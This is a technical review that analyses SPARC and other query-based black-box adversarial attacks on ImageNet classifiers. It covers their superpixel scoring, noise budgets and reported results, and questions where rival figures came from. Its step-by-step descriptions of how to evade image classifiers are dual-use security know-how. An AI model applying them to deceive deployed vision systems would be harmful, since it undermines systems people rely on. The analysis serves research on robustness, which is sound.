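The rival attacks' settings are a greater source of doubt than the seed. In one test by Yatsura and colleagues, a better schedule alone improved Square Attack by about five points, twice the margin by which it trails Superpixel Attack on average. That test used CIFAR-10, so the gain may not carry over to ImageNet, but Square Attack would be a stronger rival with a schedule tuned for adversarially trained models than with its original one.

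Oe and colleagues had already reported the average gain of 2.10 points in a September 2023 preprint, so the 2025 version does not show that Superpixel Attack outperforms attacks that appeared between the two.

Like Square Attack, Superpixel Attack limits the noise only by L∞. At a limit of 4/255, the noise on a 299 × 299 colour image has an L2 norm of about 8.1, roughly twice what Saliency Attack needed with noise three times as strong. Where two neighbouring superpixels have opposite signs, the noise jumps by 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. Many of these jumps lie along edges in the picture, so by Dong and colleagues' argument they should be harder to detect than the sides of a square.

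## SPARC: scoring superpixels by hiding them and limiting the noise

Superpixel Attack changes every pixel value by the same amount and uses superpixels only to choose the sign of each change. SPARC, which Ho and colleagues presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, gives each superpixel its own amount of noise and can leave most of the image unchanged. The attacker sets these amounts by hiding parts of the image and measuring how far the confidence in the predicted class falls. SPARC limits the L1 and L2 norms of the noise instead of the L∞ norm.

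### Quick Shift: linking pixels to denser neighbours

SPARC divides the image with Quick Shift, a method for clustering points of any kind (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008, *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking*). Like SLIC, Quick Shift treats each pixel as a point with coordinates for position and colour, but it doesn't need a grid of centres or a target number of superpixels. The documentation of VLFeat, an open-source computer vision library, describes the steps.

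1. Compute a density for each pixel i, which is high if many other pixels are close to it in both position and colour: Pᵢ ∝ Σⱼ exp(−Dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²). Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between pixels i and j, and σ sets how quickly a pixel's contribution fades with distance.
2. Link each pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density.
3. Cut every link longer than a threshold τ. The pixels that remain linked together form a superpixel.

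Suppose the densest pixel in the bagel photograph lies on the crust, and the tabletop has a density peak of its own. Most pixels on the table have a denser pixel within a distance of 2 or 3, so chains of short links connect them to the table's peak. The nearest pixel denser than that peak is on the crust, at a distance of 25 because the colours differ. With τ = 10, Quick Shift cuts this link, so the crust and the table become separate superpixels. With τ = 30, it keeps the link and they merge.

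The threshold τ limits only the length of each link, so a chain of short links can make a superpixel much wider than τ. Superpixel sizes can therefore vary greatly within one image, which affects the strength of SPARC's noise.

Vedaldi and Soatto point out that a single run gives the result for every τ, since a new threshold only cuts or restores links. The resulting divisions are nested, because raising τ merges superpixels without moving the boundaries that remain. An attack could use this to go from coarse regions to fine ones. Ho and colleagues describe only one division per image, however, so effects that cancel out within a superpixel remain undetected. They also do not report τ or the typical number of superpixels, so anyone rebuilding the attack has to guess the size of its regions.

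### Hiding superpixels one at a time or in random sets

Ho and colleagues define the importance of a superpixel Sₖ as its occlusion score:

φₖ = f_c(x) − f_c(x \ Sₖ),

where c is the class predicted for the clean image and x \ Sₖ is the image with the superpixel blanked out. An image with K superpixels takes K + 1 queries, one for the complete image and one with each superpixel hidden.

Suppose the bagel photograph had only four superpixels, A to D, and a full score of 0.90. If hiding each one in turn gave scores of 0.30, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.93, the occlusion scores would be 0.60, 0.20, 0.02 and −0.03. A matters most, C hardly matters, and D counts slightly against "bagel", because the score rises without it.

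SPARC also borrows from RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide a random set of regions, record the score, and repeat this with thousands of different sets. The importance of a region is the average score over the masks that keep it. Petsiuk and colleagues draw their masks on a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells, which they enlarge with soft edges and shift at random. Ho and colleagues use superpixels instead of grid cells. A mask M has a 1 for each superpixel it keeps and a 0 for each one it hides, and the score is

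S(k) = E[f_c(x ⊙ M) | M(k) = 1] ≈ 1/(N · E[M]) · Σᵢ f_c(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(k),

where ⊙ means applying the mask, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the probability of keeping a superpixel. Petsiuk and colleagues set this probability to one half.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits both methods into a single framework. Both replace the missing part with zeros, but occlusion removes one region from a complete image, while RISE averages over images that contain the region. The table applies both methods to the four superpixels. For RISE, hiding several superpixels is assumed to lower the score by the sum of their separate effects. The last two columns divide a budget among the superpixels in proportion to their scores, counting the negative score as zero.

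| Superpixel | Score when hidden | Occlusion score | RISE score | Share by occlusion | Share by RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.805 | 73% | 33% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.605 | 24% | 25% |
| C | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.515 | 2% | 21% |
| D | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.490 | 0% | 20% |

The two methods rank the superpixels in the same order but give them very different shares. Under this assumption, the RISE score is a constant of 0.505 plus half the occlusion score, and the constant makes up most of it. If RISE scores were used directly as weights, they would spread the noise almost evenly and put a fifth of it on a superpixel that counts against the class. Subtracting the lowest score first would restore most of the contrast. Ho and colleagues say that SPARC adapts both methods and uses "normalized confidence", but they do not explain how it combines the two scores or normalises them.

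Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding window using a deletion test, which removes pixels in order of importance and averages the class's score over the removals. A lower result means a better ranking. On ResNet-50, the result was 0.108 for RISE with 8,000 masks and 0.142 for a 64 × 64 window. The window has 441 positions if it stays inside the image, so RISE's better ranking took about 18 times as many queries.

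LIME, an older method that also hides random superpixels but fits a linear model to the results, scored 0.122. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute its worse score to its reliance on superpixels. But LIME used 1,000 samples, an eighth as many as RISE, so the test does not show how much of the gap comes from the superpixels.

### The error from too few masks

Hiding superpixels one at a time gives exact occlusion scores if the classifier always returns the same output for the same image. RISE only estimates an average. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

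SPARC averages 72 queries on untargeted attacks, including those for scoring, so it cannot use thousands of masks to compute its scores. With 70 masks, any given superpixel stays visible in about 35. If the classifier's score varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 35 masks has a standard error of about 0.05. A superpixel with an occlusion score of 0.05 raises its RISE score by only 0.025, half the standard error. Reducing the error to half of that increase would take about 1,150 masks.

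The formula adds another error because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep the superpixel visible, not the actual number. A superpixel that stays visible in 39 of the 70 masks instead of the expected 35 gets a score about 11% too high. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error without any extra queries.

Researchers who explain classifiers with RISE use far more masks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 for a grid of only 64 cells, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that RISE typically needs thousands. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 to 8,000 masks and still found background noise in some maps, which they attribute partly to sampling.

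An attack can work with a less accurate map than an explanation can. If SPARC ranks an unimportant superpixel too high, it wastes some noise and perhaps a query, but it can still find an adversarial example. With a budget of around 70 queries, though, hiding up to 69 superpixels one at a time is safer unless several regions support the class together.

### What replaces a hidden region

An attacker can hide a superpixel only by painting over it. SPARC's formulas imply filling the region with zeros, as in RISE, but *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that zero represents different colours before and after preprocessing. If a network converts pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, a zero is black before the conversion and mid-grey after it. A researcher with the whole model can apply the mask at either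 stage, but a black-box attacker controls only the submitted image and would have to paint the region grey to match a zero applied after the conversion.

The fill may itself look like evidence for some class. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain background may lead a classifier to predict a balloon. They also found that blurring small regions has little effect, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. Blur would therefore make many small superpixels seem unimportant.

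*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested filling image regions with noise, constant colours, local averages and altered frequencies on ResNet-50. The deletion test's ranking of explanation methods changed with the fill. No fill both removed the information and kept the image similar to ordinary ones. With most fills, the network still confidently predicted a class when the fill covered the whole image. An occlusion score therefore measures the effect of replacing a region with a particular pattern, which may differ from the region's contribution.

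Hiding more of the image makes the problem worse. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They found that this distortion depends strongly on how much of the image is hidden. A RISE mask hides about half of the image, while an attacker who hides one of 100 superpixels hides about 1%.

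Sridhar and colleagues reduce the distortion by fitting a linear correction to the classifier's outputs on masked images. An attacker could try the same, but would have to use some of its queries on masked images to fit the correction.

### Regions that matter together

Hiding superpixels one at a time can miss regions that give the classifier the same evidence. Suppose a photograph shows two bagels, each in its own superpixel, and either one is enough for a confidence score of 0.90. Hiding either one leaves the confidence at 0.90, so both superpixels have an occlusion score of zero. Hiding both lowers the confidence to 0.10.

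RISE detects this because some masks hide both bagels. Masks that keep a particular bagel average 0.90. Masks that keep a particular irrelevant superpixel hide both bagels a quarter of the time, so they average 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. Each bagel therefore scores 0.20 higher than an irrelevant superpixel, a gap large enough to detect with a few dozen masks.

Covert and colleagues treat regions as players in a cooperative game and recommend the Shapley value, which averages a region's contribution over every order in which the regions could be added. Each of the two bagels has a Shapley value of 0.40, and together they account for the full fall of 0.80. Calculating the values exactly for K superpixels could require testing all 2^K combinations, so an attacker would again have to sample.

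The size of the regions also matters. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject. SPARC's ranking may therefore change with the threshold τ, even for the same image and classifier.

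### Important when hidden, sensitive to noise

SPARC hides a superpixel to determine how much noise to add to it, but hiding and adding noise are different changes. Ancona and colleagues distinguish global methods, which measure what a feature contributes compared with a baseline such as zero, from local methods, which measure the effect of a tiny change. In their example, a model predicts capital from two investments as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. An extra dollar always adds more to the predicted capital if it goes into the second investment. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, removing the first lowers the predicted capital by 105,000 dollars, while removing the second lowers it by only 10,000.

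The same happens with pixels. If the classifier is roughly linear and the fill is black, hiding superpixel k lowers the score by Σ gᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the i-th value in the superpixel and gᵢ is the derivative of the score with respect to it. Adding δ to the whole superpixel changes the score by δ · Σ gᵢ. A pale plate with values around 0.9 would have nine times the occlusion score of a dark cup with values around 0.1 and the same derivatives, although the same noise would change the classifier's score equally for both. A completely black superpixel would have an occlusion score of zero, however sensitive the classifier was to changes in it.

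Picard and colleagues prove a related result for linear models. Occlusion and RISE give the best rankings if the deletion test replaces pixels with zeros, but the plain gradient does if the test adds random noise. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that no map with one number per input value can satisfy both the local and global notions of importance. Even a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, so D numbers cannot describe it fully.

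Saliency Attack avoids the mismatch by ranking its blocks with the actual noise. This takes two queries per region instead of one, but it also shows whether the region should become lighter or darker, which an occlusion score does not.

The two kinds of importance overlap, since noise on the main object tends to be more effective than noise on the background. Hiding superpixels is therefore a reasonable way to find the object without a separate detector or a class activation map, but it gives weaker evidence about which parts of the object to change and by how much.

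### An L1 budget shared by importance

In the first phase of an untargeted attack, SPARC changes all n pixels of a superpixel by

δ = B · w / n,

where B is the L1 budget and w is the superpixel's normalised importance. Ho and colleagues set B to 20. If Quick Shift divides a 299 × 299 image into 100 superpixels, they have an average of 894 pixels. With w = 1, such a superpixel changes by 20/894 = 0.0224, or 5.7 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. With w = 0.1, the change is 0.00224, or 0.57 levels.

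Rounding may remove changes this small, because an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. For a superpixel of 894 pixels, any weight below about 0.088 gives a change of less than half a level, which rounds to zero. If the weights of 100 superpixels add up to 1, the average weight is 0.01, so most of the superpixels would stay unchanged unless the classifier accepts unrounded values.

Dividing by n gives small superpixels stronger noise. At w = 1, the pixels in a 100-pixel superpixel change by 0.2, or 51 levels, and those in a 20-pixel superpixel change by the whole range from black to white. A superpixel adds B · w to the L1 norm whatever its size, but the noise is more visible when it is concentrated on fewer pixels. Without an L∞ limit, only the range of pixel values caps the change.

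Whether the noise stays within the budget depends on the normalisation. If the weights add up to 1, the changes add up to B. If SPARC divides every score by the highest one, the top superpixel has w = 1 and uses the entire budget. For the four superpixels above, the occlusion weights would then be 1, 0.33, 0.03 and 0, and the total would be 1.37 times B. In either case, changing all three colour channels by δ would triple the norm.

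The attack adds noise to the superpixels in chunks, starting with the most important, and stops once the classifier errs. Each chunk contains 5% of the superpixels, with a minimum of two. If there are 100 superpixels and each chunk takes one query, the first phase needs at most 20 queries. Testing five superpixels together saves queries, but the attacker cannot tell whether one of them did harm.

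Ho and colleagues argue that this reduces the number of queries from the order of K to the order of m*, the number of superpixels changed before the classifier errs. That is true only for adding the noise, because scoring the superpixels by hiding each in turn still takes K + 1 queries. With 100 superpixels, this scoring would take most of the queries.

If the first phase fails, SPARC applies what remains of an L2 budget of 20 to the most important superpixels, by default the top 5%. Ho and colleagues call these changes stronger, but the printed rule is δ · δ, and squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. A change of 0.0224 becomes 0.0005, which is about 45 times weaker. Spreading the whole L2 budget evenly over the top five of 100 superpixels would change 13,410 colour values by 0.17 each, or 44 levels. That would be stronger, so the printed rule is probably a misprint or leaves out a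 scaling factor. Ho and colleagues also do not explain how the attack chooses the sign of the noise in either phase.

### What the argument about norms establishes

To justify the two budgets, Ho and colleagues compare how fast the norms grow as the attack changes more superpixels. With εₖ for the change in superpixel k, they write

‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂ ≈ Σ nₖεₖ / √(Σ nₖεₖ²) ~ √K_eff,

where K_eff is the effective number of changed superpixels. They conclude that the L2 norm grows more slowly than the L1 norm.

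The last step leaves out the size of the superpixels. If every pixel in K superpixels of n pixels each changes by ε, the fraction is Knε / (√(Kn) · ε) = √(Kn), not √K. For five superpixels of 894 pixels in a greyscale image, that is 67 instead of 2.2. In general, when m values change by the same amount, the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm is √m, however the values are grouped, so four superpixels of 100 pixels have the same norms as one of 400.

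The conclusion about growth still holds for superpixels of equal size that change equally. Doubling their number doubles the L1 norm but multiplies the L2 norm by only 1.41. However, the same is true of squares or randomly scattered pixels, so this is not a reason to prefer superpixels or to attack the most important ones first.

### Where each norm would put the noise

We can judge the budget better by asking how an attacker should divide it among superpixels. Let aₖ = |Σ gᵢ| / nₖ be the absolute value of the average derivative in superpixel k. If we again assume that the margin loss is linear, changing the superpixel by δₖ in the right direction lowers the loss by nₖaₖδₖ.

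Under an L1 limit, this change adds nₖδₖ to the norm, so each unit of norm produces a fall of aₖ. The attacker should change only the superpixel with the highest aₖ until its pixels reach 0 or 1, then move to the next highest. Under an L2 limit, the change adds nₖδₖ² to the squared norm, so each further increase in δₖ adds more than the last. The best choice makes the fall per unit of squared norm equal across superpixels, which happens when δₖ is proportional to aₖ.

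Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the corresponding rules for single pixel values. The best L2 step is proportional to the gradient. With no other constraints, the best L1 step changes only the value with the steepest derivative.

For example, a greyscale image might have two superpixels, A with 400 pixels and an average derivative of 0.003, and B with 1,600 pixels and an average derivative of 0.001. Their total effects are 1.2 and 1.6, so B is more important as a whole, although A is three times as sensitive per pixel. The table compares three ways of dividing the noise between them.

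| Allocation | Change in A | Change in B | L1 | L2 | Fall in margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in A, the best choice for L1 ≤ 20 | 0.0500 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.060 |
| SPARC's rule with B = 20, shared by total effect | 0.0214 | 0.0071 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.037 |
| Proportional to sensitivity, the best choice for L2 ≤ 1 | 0.0416 | 0.0139 | 38.8 | 1.00 | 0.072 |

SPARC's rule achieves only 62% of the largest fall possible with the same L1 norm. The changes in its row have the same 3 : 1 ratio as those in the last row. This is because, if w is proportional to a superpixel's total effect nₖaₖ, dividing by nₖ makes the change proportional to aₖ, which is the best direction under an L2 limit. So SPARC distributes its changes as an L2 attack would, even though it limits their L1 norm.

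This supports the rule, since a small L2 norm is one of SPARC's aims. But the benefit depends on w measuring the total effect of adding noise to a superpixel, and occlusion scores measure the effect of hiding it. With black fill, the plate would again get nine times as much weight as the cup.

Ho and colleagues instead measure cumulative "attack strength", the sum of each superpixel's occlusion score times the size of its noise. If size means the L1 norm, sharing the budget is not the best choice by this measure either. For the four superpixels in the first table, dividing a budget of 20 according to occlusion score gives a strength of 9.8, while spending it all on A gives 12.

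### Searches with a true L1 limit

An attack that makes full use of an L1 limit produces sparse noise, unlike SPARC's smooth patches. Since pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the best step for a linear loss pushes the value with the steepest derivative all the way to 0 or 1, then the next steepest, until the budget runs out. Croce and Hein calculate that, for randomly chosen pixel values and realistic limits ε, this changes somewhat more than 2ε values on average. With SPARC's budget of 20, that would be just over 40 of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image.

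They also adapted Square Attack to an L1 limit. Clipping each candidate to the valid range worked poorly, so at every step their version triples the square's noise, then moves the result to the nearest image that satisfies both the L1 limit and the range. This makes the noise sparser and the attack more effective. With a limit of 12 and 5,000 queries, it beat two other black-box attacks on all 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested. On one classifier trained to resist L∞ perturbations, it reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 28.0%, while the better of the other two attacks reduced it to 57.6%. Square regions can therefore work under a real L1 limit if the search accounts for the limit's geometry.

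Cristofari and Rinaldi (2020), in *A derivative-free method for structured optimization problems*, search the permitted perturbations more directly. Every perturbation with an L1 norm of at most ε is a weighted average of perturbations that change a single value by +ε or −ε. Cristofari and Rinaldi call these single-value perturbations atoms, and an image with d values has 2d of them. Their method, ORD, keeps a small set of atoms and repeats three steps.

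1. Adjust the weights of the current atoms by shifting weight from one to another, and keep a shift only if the loss falls far enough.
2. Test atoms outside the set and add one if it lowers the loss.
3. Drop atoms that no longer have any weight.

Unlike SPARC, ORD does not fix in advance where to put the noise. It shifts weight to the values that prove most effective, and most of the others never receive any. In tests on small images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with one image from each class, ORD succeeded every time. It changed an average of less than 0.7% of the pixels in the digit images and about 0.2% in the CIFAR-10 images, or roughly two pixels out of 1,024.

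These results do not show that ORD would be practical on large photographs. Cristofari and Rinaldi allowed 100 queries for each pixel value plus 100 more, or 307,300 for a CIFAR-10 image, and tried up to 20 values of ε. At the same rate, the limit for a 299 × 299 colour image would be about 27 million queries. An attacker could reduce the number of atoms by using one for each superpixel, channel and sign, so 100 superpixels would give 600 atoms. The L1 limit would then favour changing a few superpixels strongly.

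*GeoDA* (2020) instead produces sparse noise by using queries to approximate the boundary between two classes as a flat surface. It then pushes the most influential pixel values to the ends of their range until the image crosses that surface. A binary search finds the smallest number of values it needs to change.

None of these attacks would produce SPARC's kind of perturbation. Turning a few pixels black or white keeps the L1 norm small, but the specks may be easy to see on a smooth surface. SPARC's noise is smooth because every pixel in a superpixel changes by the same amount, and faint because the rule spreads each share over the whole superpixel.

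### Targeted attacks: directions from other photographs

The occlusion scores give little guidance for a targeted attack because they show which superpixels support the original class, and noise that weakens "bagel" need not strengthen "grand piano". Scoring the superpixels for the target class instead would hardly help at the start, when that class has a score of 0.0006% and hiding a region can barely lower it.

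SPARC therefore takes its directions from photographs of the target class. It subtracts the original image x from a target image z to get a direction d = z − x, and adds both d and −d to a pool of candidates. When progress stalls, the attack adds more directions to the pool, and at the end of each iteration it removes those it has not used. The L1 budget rises to 100 and the L2 budget stays at 20. A search ends after at most 100 iterations or 20,000 queries.

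Moving a fraction α of the way along d mixes the two photographs:

x + αd = (1 − α)x + αz.

If a pixel has a value of 0.7 on the bagel and 0.1 on the piano, a step of α = 0.05 lowers it by 0.03. At α = 1, the image has become the piano, which the classifier presumably recognises, so the path must eventually reach the target class, but it may do so only after a change far larger than the limits allow. A full step is another global change, and its success does not guarantee that a small step in the same direction helps. Including −d lets the attack move in the opposite direction where that works better.

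SPARC is supposed to change each superpixel uniformly, but the difference d between two photographs varies from pixel to pixel. Averaging d within each superpixel would make the change uniform, though Ho and colleagues do not say whether the attack does this.

The attacker also needs images of the target class for the pool. These are easy to find for ImageNet classes such as grand pianos, but may be hard to get for a classifier that recognises a company's employees or the defects on its production line. Ho and colleagues allow for this by defining a black-box attacker as one who may have the test dataset as well as the model's outputs. Square Attack's targeted version needs only the name of the class and its score.

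## SPARC's reported results and what they can be compared with

Ho and colleagues tested SPARC on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly before the attack. They compared it with five attacks that do not use superpixels.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Queries | L2 | Targeted success | Queries | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious Attack | 96.5% | 997 | 3.957 | 63.4% | 5,075 | 8.422 |
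| SimBA | 99.0% | 1,433 | 3.958 | 74.4% | 5,762 | 8.424 |
| EigenBA | 98.6% | 383 | 3.622 | 80.6% | 2,730 | 7.926 |
| Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 5.0 | 78.0% | 16,746 | 3.0 |
| BABIES-DCT | 87.9% | 1,907 | 5.0 | 99.2% | 9,429 | 12.0 |
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.622 | 65.7% | 1,614 | 0.482 |

In the untargeted test, SPARC had the highest success rate, used the fewest queries and had the smallest L2 norm. In the targeted test, it again used the fewest queries and had the smallest norm, but four of the five other methods had higher success rates.

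Ho and colleagues do not state whether they ran the rival attacks themselves. Most of the figures for those attacks match results in earlier papers, some of which used different networks, images or limits.

### How SimBA, EigenBA and BABIES work

*Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attack via Exploiting Loss Smoothness* (Tran, Lu and Zhang, 2021) describes SimBA, one of the simplest score-based attacks. The attacker starts with a set of directions at right angles to each other, such as one for each pixel value. At each step, SimBA picks a direction q at random, subtracts εq from the image and queries the classifier with the result. If the true class's score has not fallen, SimBA tries adding εq, and if that also fails, it moves on. A step therefore takes one or two queries. Because the directions are at right angles, the squared norms of the steps add. T successful steps in different directions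 therefore give an L2 norm of ε√T. With ε = 0.2, a norm of 3.958 corresponds to about 392 successful steps.

EigenBA, from Zhou, Cui and colleagues' *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020), uses a surrogate model to choose better directions. It takes the surrogate's lower layers, which turn an image into a shorter list of features, and computes the matrix J of the features' derivatives with respect to the pixel values. A small perturbation δ changes the features by about Jδ. EigenBA first tries the δ of a given length that changes the features most, then the most effective δ at right angles to it, and so on. It tests each on the target with both signs, as SimBA does. This works well if the target responds to similar features.

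BABIES-DCT uses wave patterns as directions. Tran, Lu and Zhang, in *Exploiting the local parabolic landscapes of adversarial losses*, found that the loss along a low-frequency wave is close to a parabola, while the loss along a single pixel value often has sharp bends. The attack queries the image with the wave added and with it subtracted. If neither lowers the loss, it fits a parabola through the three known losses and moves to the lowest point, at a distance of

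γ = (ε/2) · (L₋ − L₊) / (L₊ − 2L₀ + L₋),

where L₀ is the current loss and L₊ and L₋ are the losses after adding and subtracting the wave. If these are 0.60, 0.61 and 0.65, the attack moves a third of a step in the positive direction. It estimates the new loss from the parabola, at about 0.597, so the move costs no further query.

### Where the rivals' figures come from

In SPARC's table, 17 of the 18 figures for Parsimonious Attack, SimBA and EigenBA are identical to those in Zhou and colleagues' results. The exception is SimBA's targeted success rate, which is 74.4% in SPARC's table and 77.4% in Zhou and colleagues' results, possibly because of a typing error. But Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, not Inception-v3. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and adjusted the step sizes until the attacks had similar average L2 norms, instead of setting a common L2 limit. EigenBA also used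 a ResNet-18 surrogate, so it is not purely score-based.

The matching query averages leave out failed attacks. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, EigenBA's targeted average rises from 2,730 to 4,140. If SPARC's average of 1,614 also covers only successes, it would rise to about 4,490, which is higher than EigenBA's.

Zhou and colleagues also tested SimBA-DCT, which uses wave patterns and is a stronger baseline than plain SimBA, but SPARC's table omits it. The untargeted version of SimBA-DCT succeeded on 98.8% of images with 947 queries and an L2 norm of 3.083.

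The untargeted Square Attack row in SPARC's table matches the result that Andriushchenko and colleagues report for Inception-v3, the network SPARC attacked, with an L2 limit of 5. If the SimBA row comes from ResNet-50, the table can't be used to rank SimBA against Square Attack. It lists success rates of 99.0% for SimBA and 92.9% for Square Attack, but on ResNet-50 Square Attack reached 99.3% with 616 queries, although its L2 limit of 5 allowed more noise than SimBA used on average.

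It is unclear where the figures in Square Attack's targeted row come from. The norm of 3.0 is smaller than the one in the untargeted row, although targeted attacks normally need more noise. In their 2021 paper, Tran and colleagues measured a success rate of 95.0% for targeted Square Attack on Inception-v3, with 15,211 queries and an average norm of 11.9.

The BABIES-DCT norms of 5.0 and 12.0 are the limits that Tran and colleagues set for untargeted and targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks. The average L2 column in SPARC's table therefore seems to mix averages with limits. Tran and colleagues allowed 10,000 and 50,000 queries and used images from ImageNetV2, a separate test set.

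The untargeted figures also look like results for Inception-v3. In the supplementary material to the same paper, Tran, Lu and Zhang report 20 runs with different random seeds on 200 images. These averaged 2,084 queries and 91.1% success on Inception-v3, and 1,240 queries and 99.5% success on ResNet-50. SPARC's table lists 1,907 queries and 87.9% success, which is much closer to the Inception-v3 averages.

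The ranking of BABIES-DCT and Square Attack also suggests that the rows in SPARC's table come from different tests. Square Attack's success rate is five percentage points higher in that table, but BABIES-DCT succeeded slightly more often when Tran and colleagues ran both attacks on the same images.

### The comparison with superpixel attacks

Ho and colleagues compare only untargeted success rates with those of earlier superpixel attacks. They give 67.4% for M-SAI-FGM, 87.2% for Superpixel Attack and 87.5% for Saliency Attack.

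Superpixel Attack's rate differs only in the last digit from the 87.28% that Oe and colleagues measured on an ordinary ResNet-50 under an L∞ limit. Their figure also counts images that the network misclassified before the attack.

The 87.5% given for Saliency Attack matches its success rate on Inception-v3 with 30,000 queries and a visibility threshold. Without the threshold, its success rate was 94.8%. Ho and colleagues report no such threshold for SPARC, so 94.8% is the fairer figure to compare. Using it reduces SPARC's lead from 12.1 percentage points to 4.8.

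M-SAI-FGM's 67.4% describes an attacker with different access, whatever test it comes from, because that attack needs gradients.

The table shows the conditions behind the matching figures.

| Rival | Matching source | Network | Limit on the noise | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious Attack, SimBA, EigenBA | Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Similar average L2 | 10,000 |
| Square Attack, untargeted | Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception-v3 | L2 ≤ 5 | 10,000 |
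| BABIES-DCT (norms only) | Tran and colleagues | Inception-v3 or ResNet-50 | L2 ≤ 5, or 12 if targeted | 10,000, or 50,000 if targeted |
| Superpixel Attack | Oe and colleagues | ResNet-50 | L∞ | 1,000 |
| Saliency Attack | Dai and colleagues | Inception-v3 | L∞ ≤ 0.05 and MAD ≤ 30 | 30,000 |

A new test on Inception-v3 would be very unlikely to reproduce 17 figures from ResNet-50 exactly, though the matches do not prove that Ho and colleagues copied them. If they did, the differences between SPARC and its rivals reflect the network, the images and the limits as well as the attack.

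Copying rivals' results instead of running new tests would not always have favoured SPARC. Parsimonious Attack's L2 norm of 3.957 is equivalent to changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual size for ResNet-50, by about 0.01. At that L∞ limit, Moon and colleagues' own test on Inception-v3 gave a success rate of 81.3% and an average of 2,141 queries. SPARC's table lists the attack with a 96.5% success rate and an average of 997 queries, so a new test on Inception-v3 would probably have made it look weaker.

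### What the 72 queries pay for

The average of 72 queries includes the queries used to score the superpixels. Ho and colleagues do not state how many masks they used, but this average limits the number, since adding noise to every superpixel takes about 20 chunks of 5% each.

Suppose SPARC uses one query on the clean image and one on each chunk. If the attack always succeeded with the first chunk, 70 queries would be left for scoring, and if it always needed all 20 chunks, 51 would be left. If it had to try each chunk both lighter and darker, a full pass would take 40 queries and leave 31. SPARC can therefore use at most about 70 masks per image on average, so it could hide superpixels one at a time only if the images averaged no more than about 70 superpixels.

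Ho and colleagues claim that the number of queries falls from the order of K to the order of m*, but this excludes the queries used to score the superpixels. For an image with K = 60 superpixels and chunks of three, adding the noise takes three queries if the classifier errs after m* = 9 superpixels. Scoring the superpixels beforehand takes 61 queries, one for the clean image and one with each superpixel hidden in turn, so the total is 64.

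An attacker who skipped the scoring and added noise in random order could go through all 60 superpixels in 20 queries. A perfect ranking can save at most 19 of these queries, but producing it takes about 60. Scoring therefore cannot reduce the number of queries in the first phase if the attack succeeds within one pass both with and without it.

Scoring could still make the attack succeed more often or with less noise, because the scores also determine how strongly each superpixel changes. A test with equal weights and a random order would measure how much the scores contribute, but Ho and colleagues don't report one.

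### Would the noise survive in a saved image?

The targeted attack's L2 norm of 0.482 is extremely small. If the noise is spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image, each value changes by

0.482 / √268,203 = 0.00093,

or 0.24 of one level on the scale from 0 to 255. This assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the norm covers all three colour channels. A researcher can pass such fractions directly to the network, but saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round every change to zero and restore the original.

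Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196. With a norm of 0.482, at most about 60,400 values can change by half a level, which is 22.5% of the image. Rounding would make each of those changes a full level and double the norm to 0.964. If Ho and colleagues measured 0.482 after rounding, at most about 15,100 values, or 5.6%, can differ from the original. In an image with 100 superpixels of equal size, that is fewer than six superpixels.

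The evenly spread noise would still round to zero if the norm were measured in other ways. The change would be 0.41 of a level if the norm covered only one channel, and 0.12 of a level if pixel values ran from −1 to 1, as some networks require. The untargeted norm of 2.622, however, corresponds to 1.3 levels per value, so that noise could remain after rounding even if it covered the whole image.

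SPARC's targeted norm is also, surprisingly, less than a fifth of its untargeted norm. For the three attacks that Zhou and colleagues tested, the targeted norm was about twice the untargeted one. An image that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class is also a successful untargeted example, so if SPARC's norms are correct, its untargeted attack added much more noise than many of the images needed.

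The L1 limits may explain part of this. The targeted attack has an L1 budget of 100. Noise that changes 43,000 values equally reaches this budget when each value has changed by 0.59 of a level, which gives an L2 norm of 0.482. The attack's L2 budget of 20 is about 41 times larger, so it would hardly constrain such noise. In that case, the small norm reflects a tight L1 limit, which may also have caused many of the failures.

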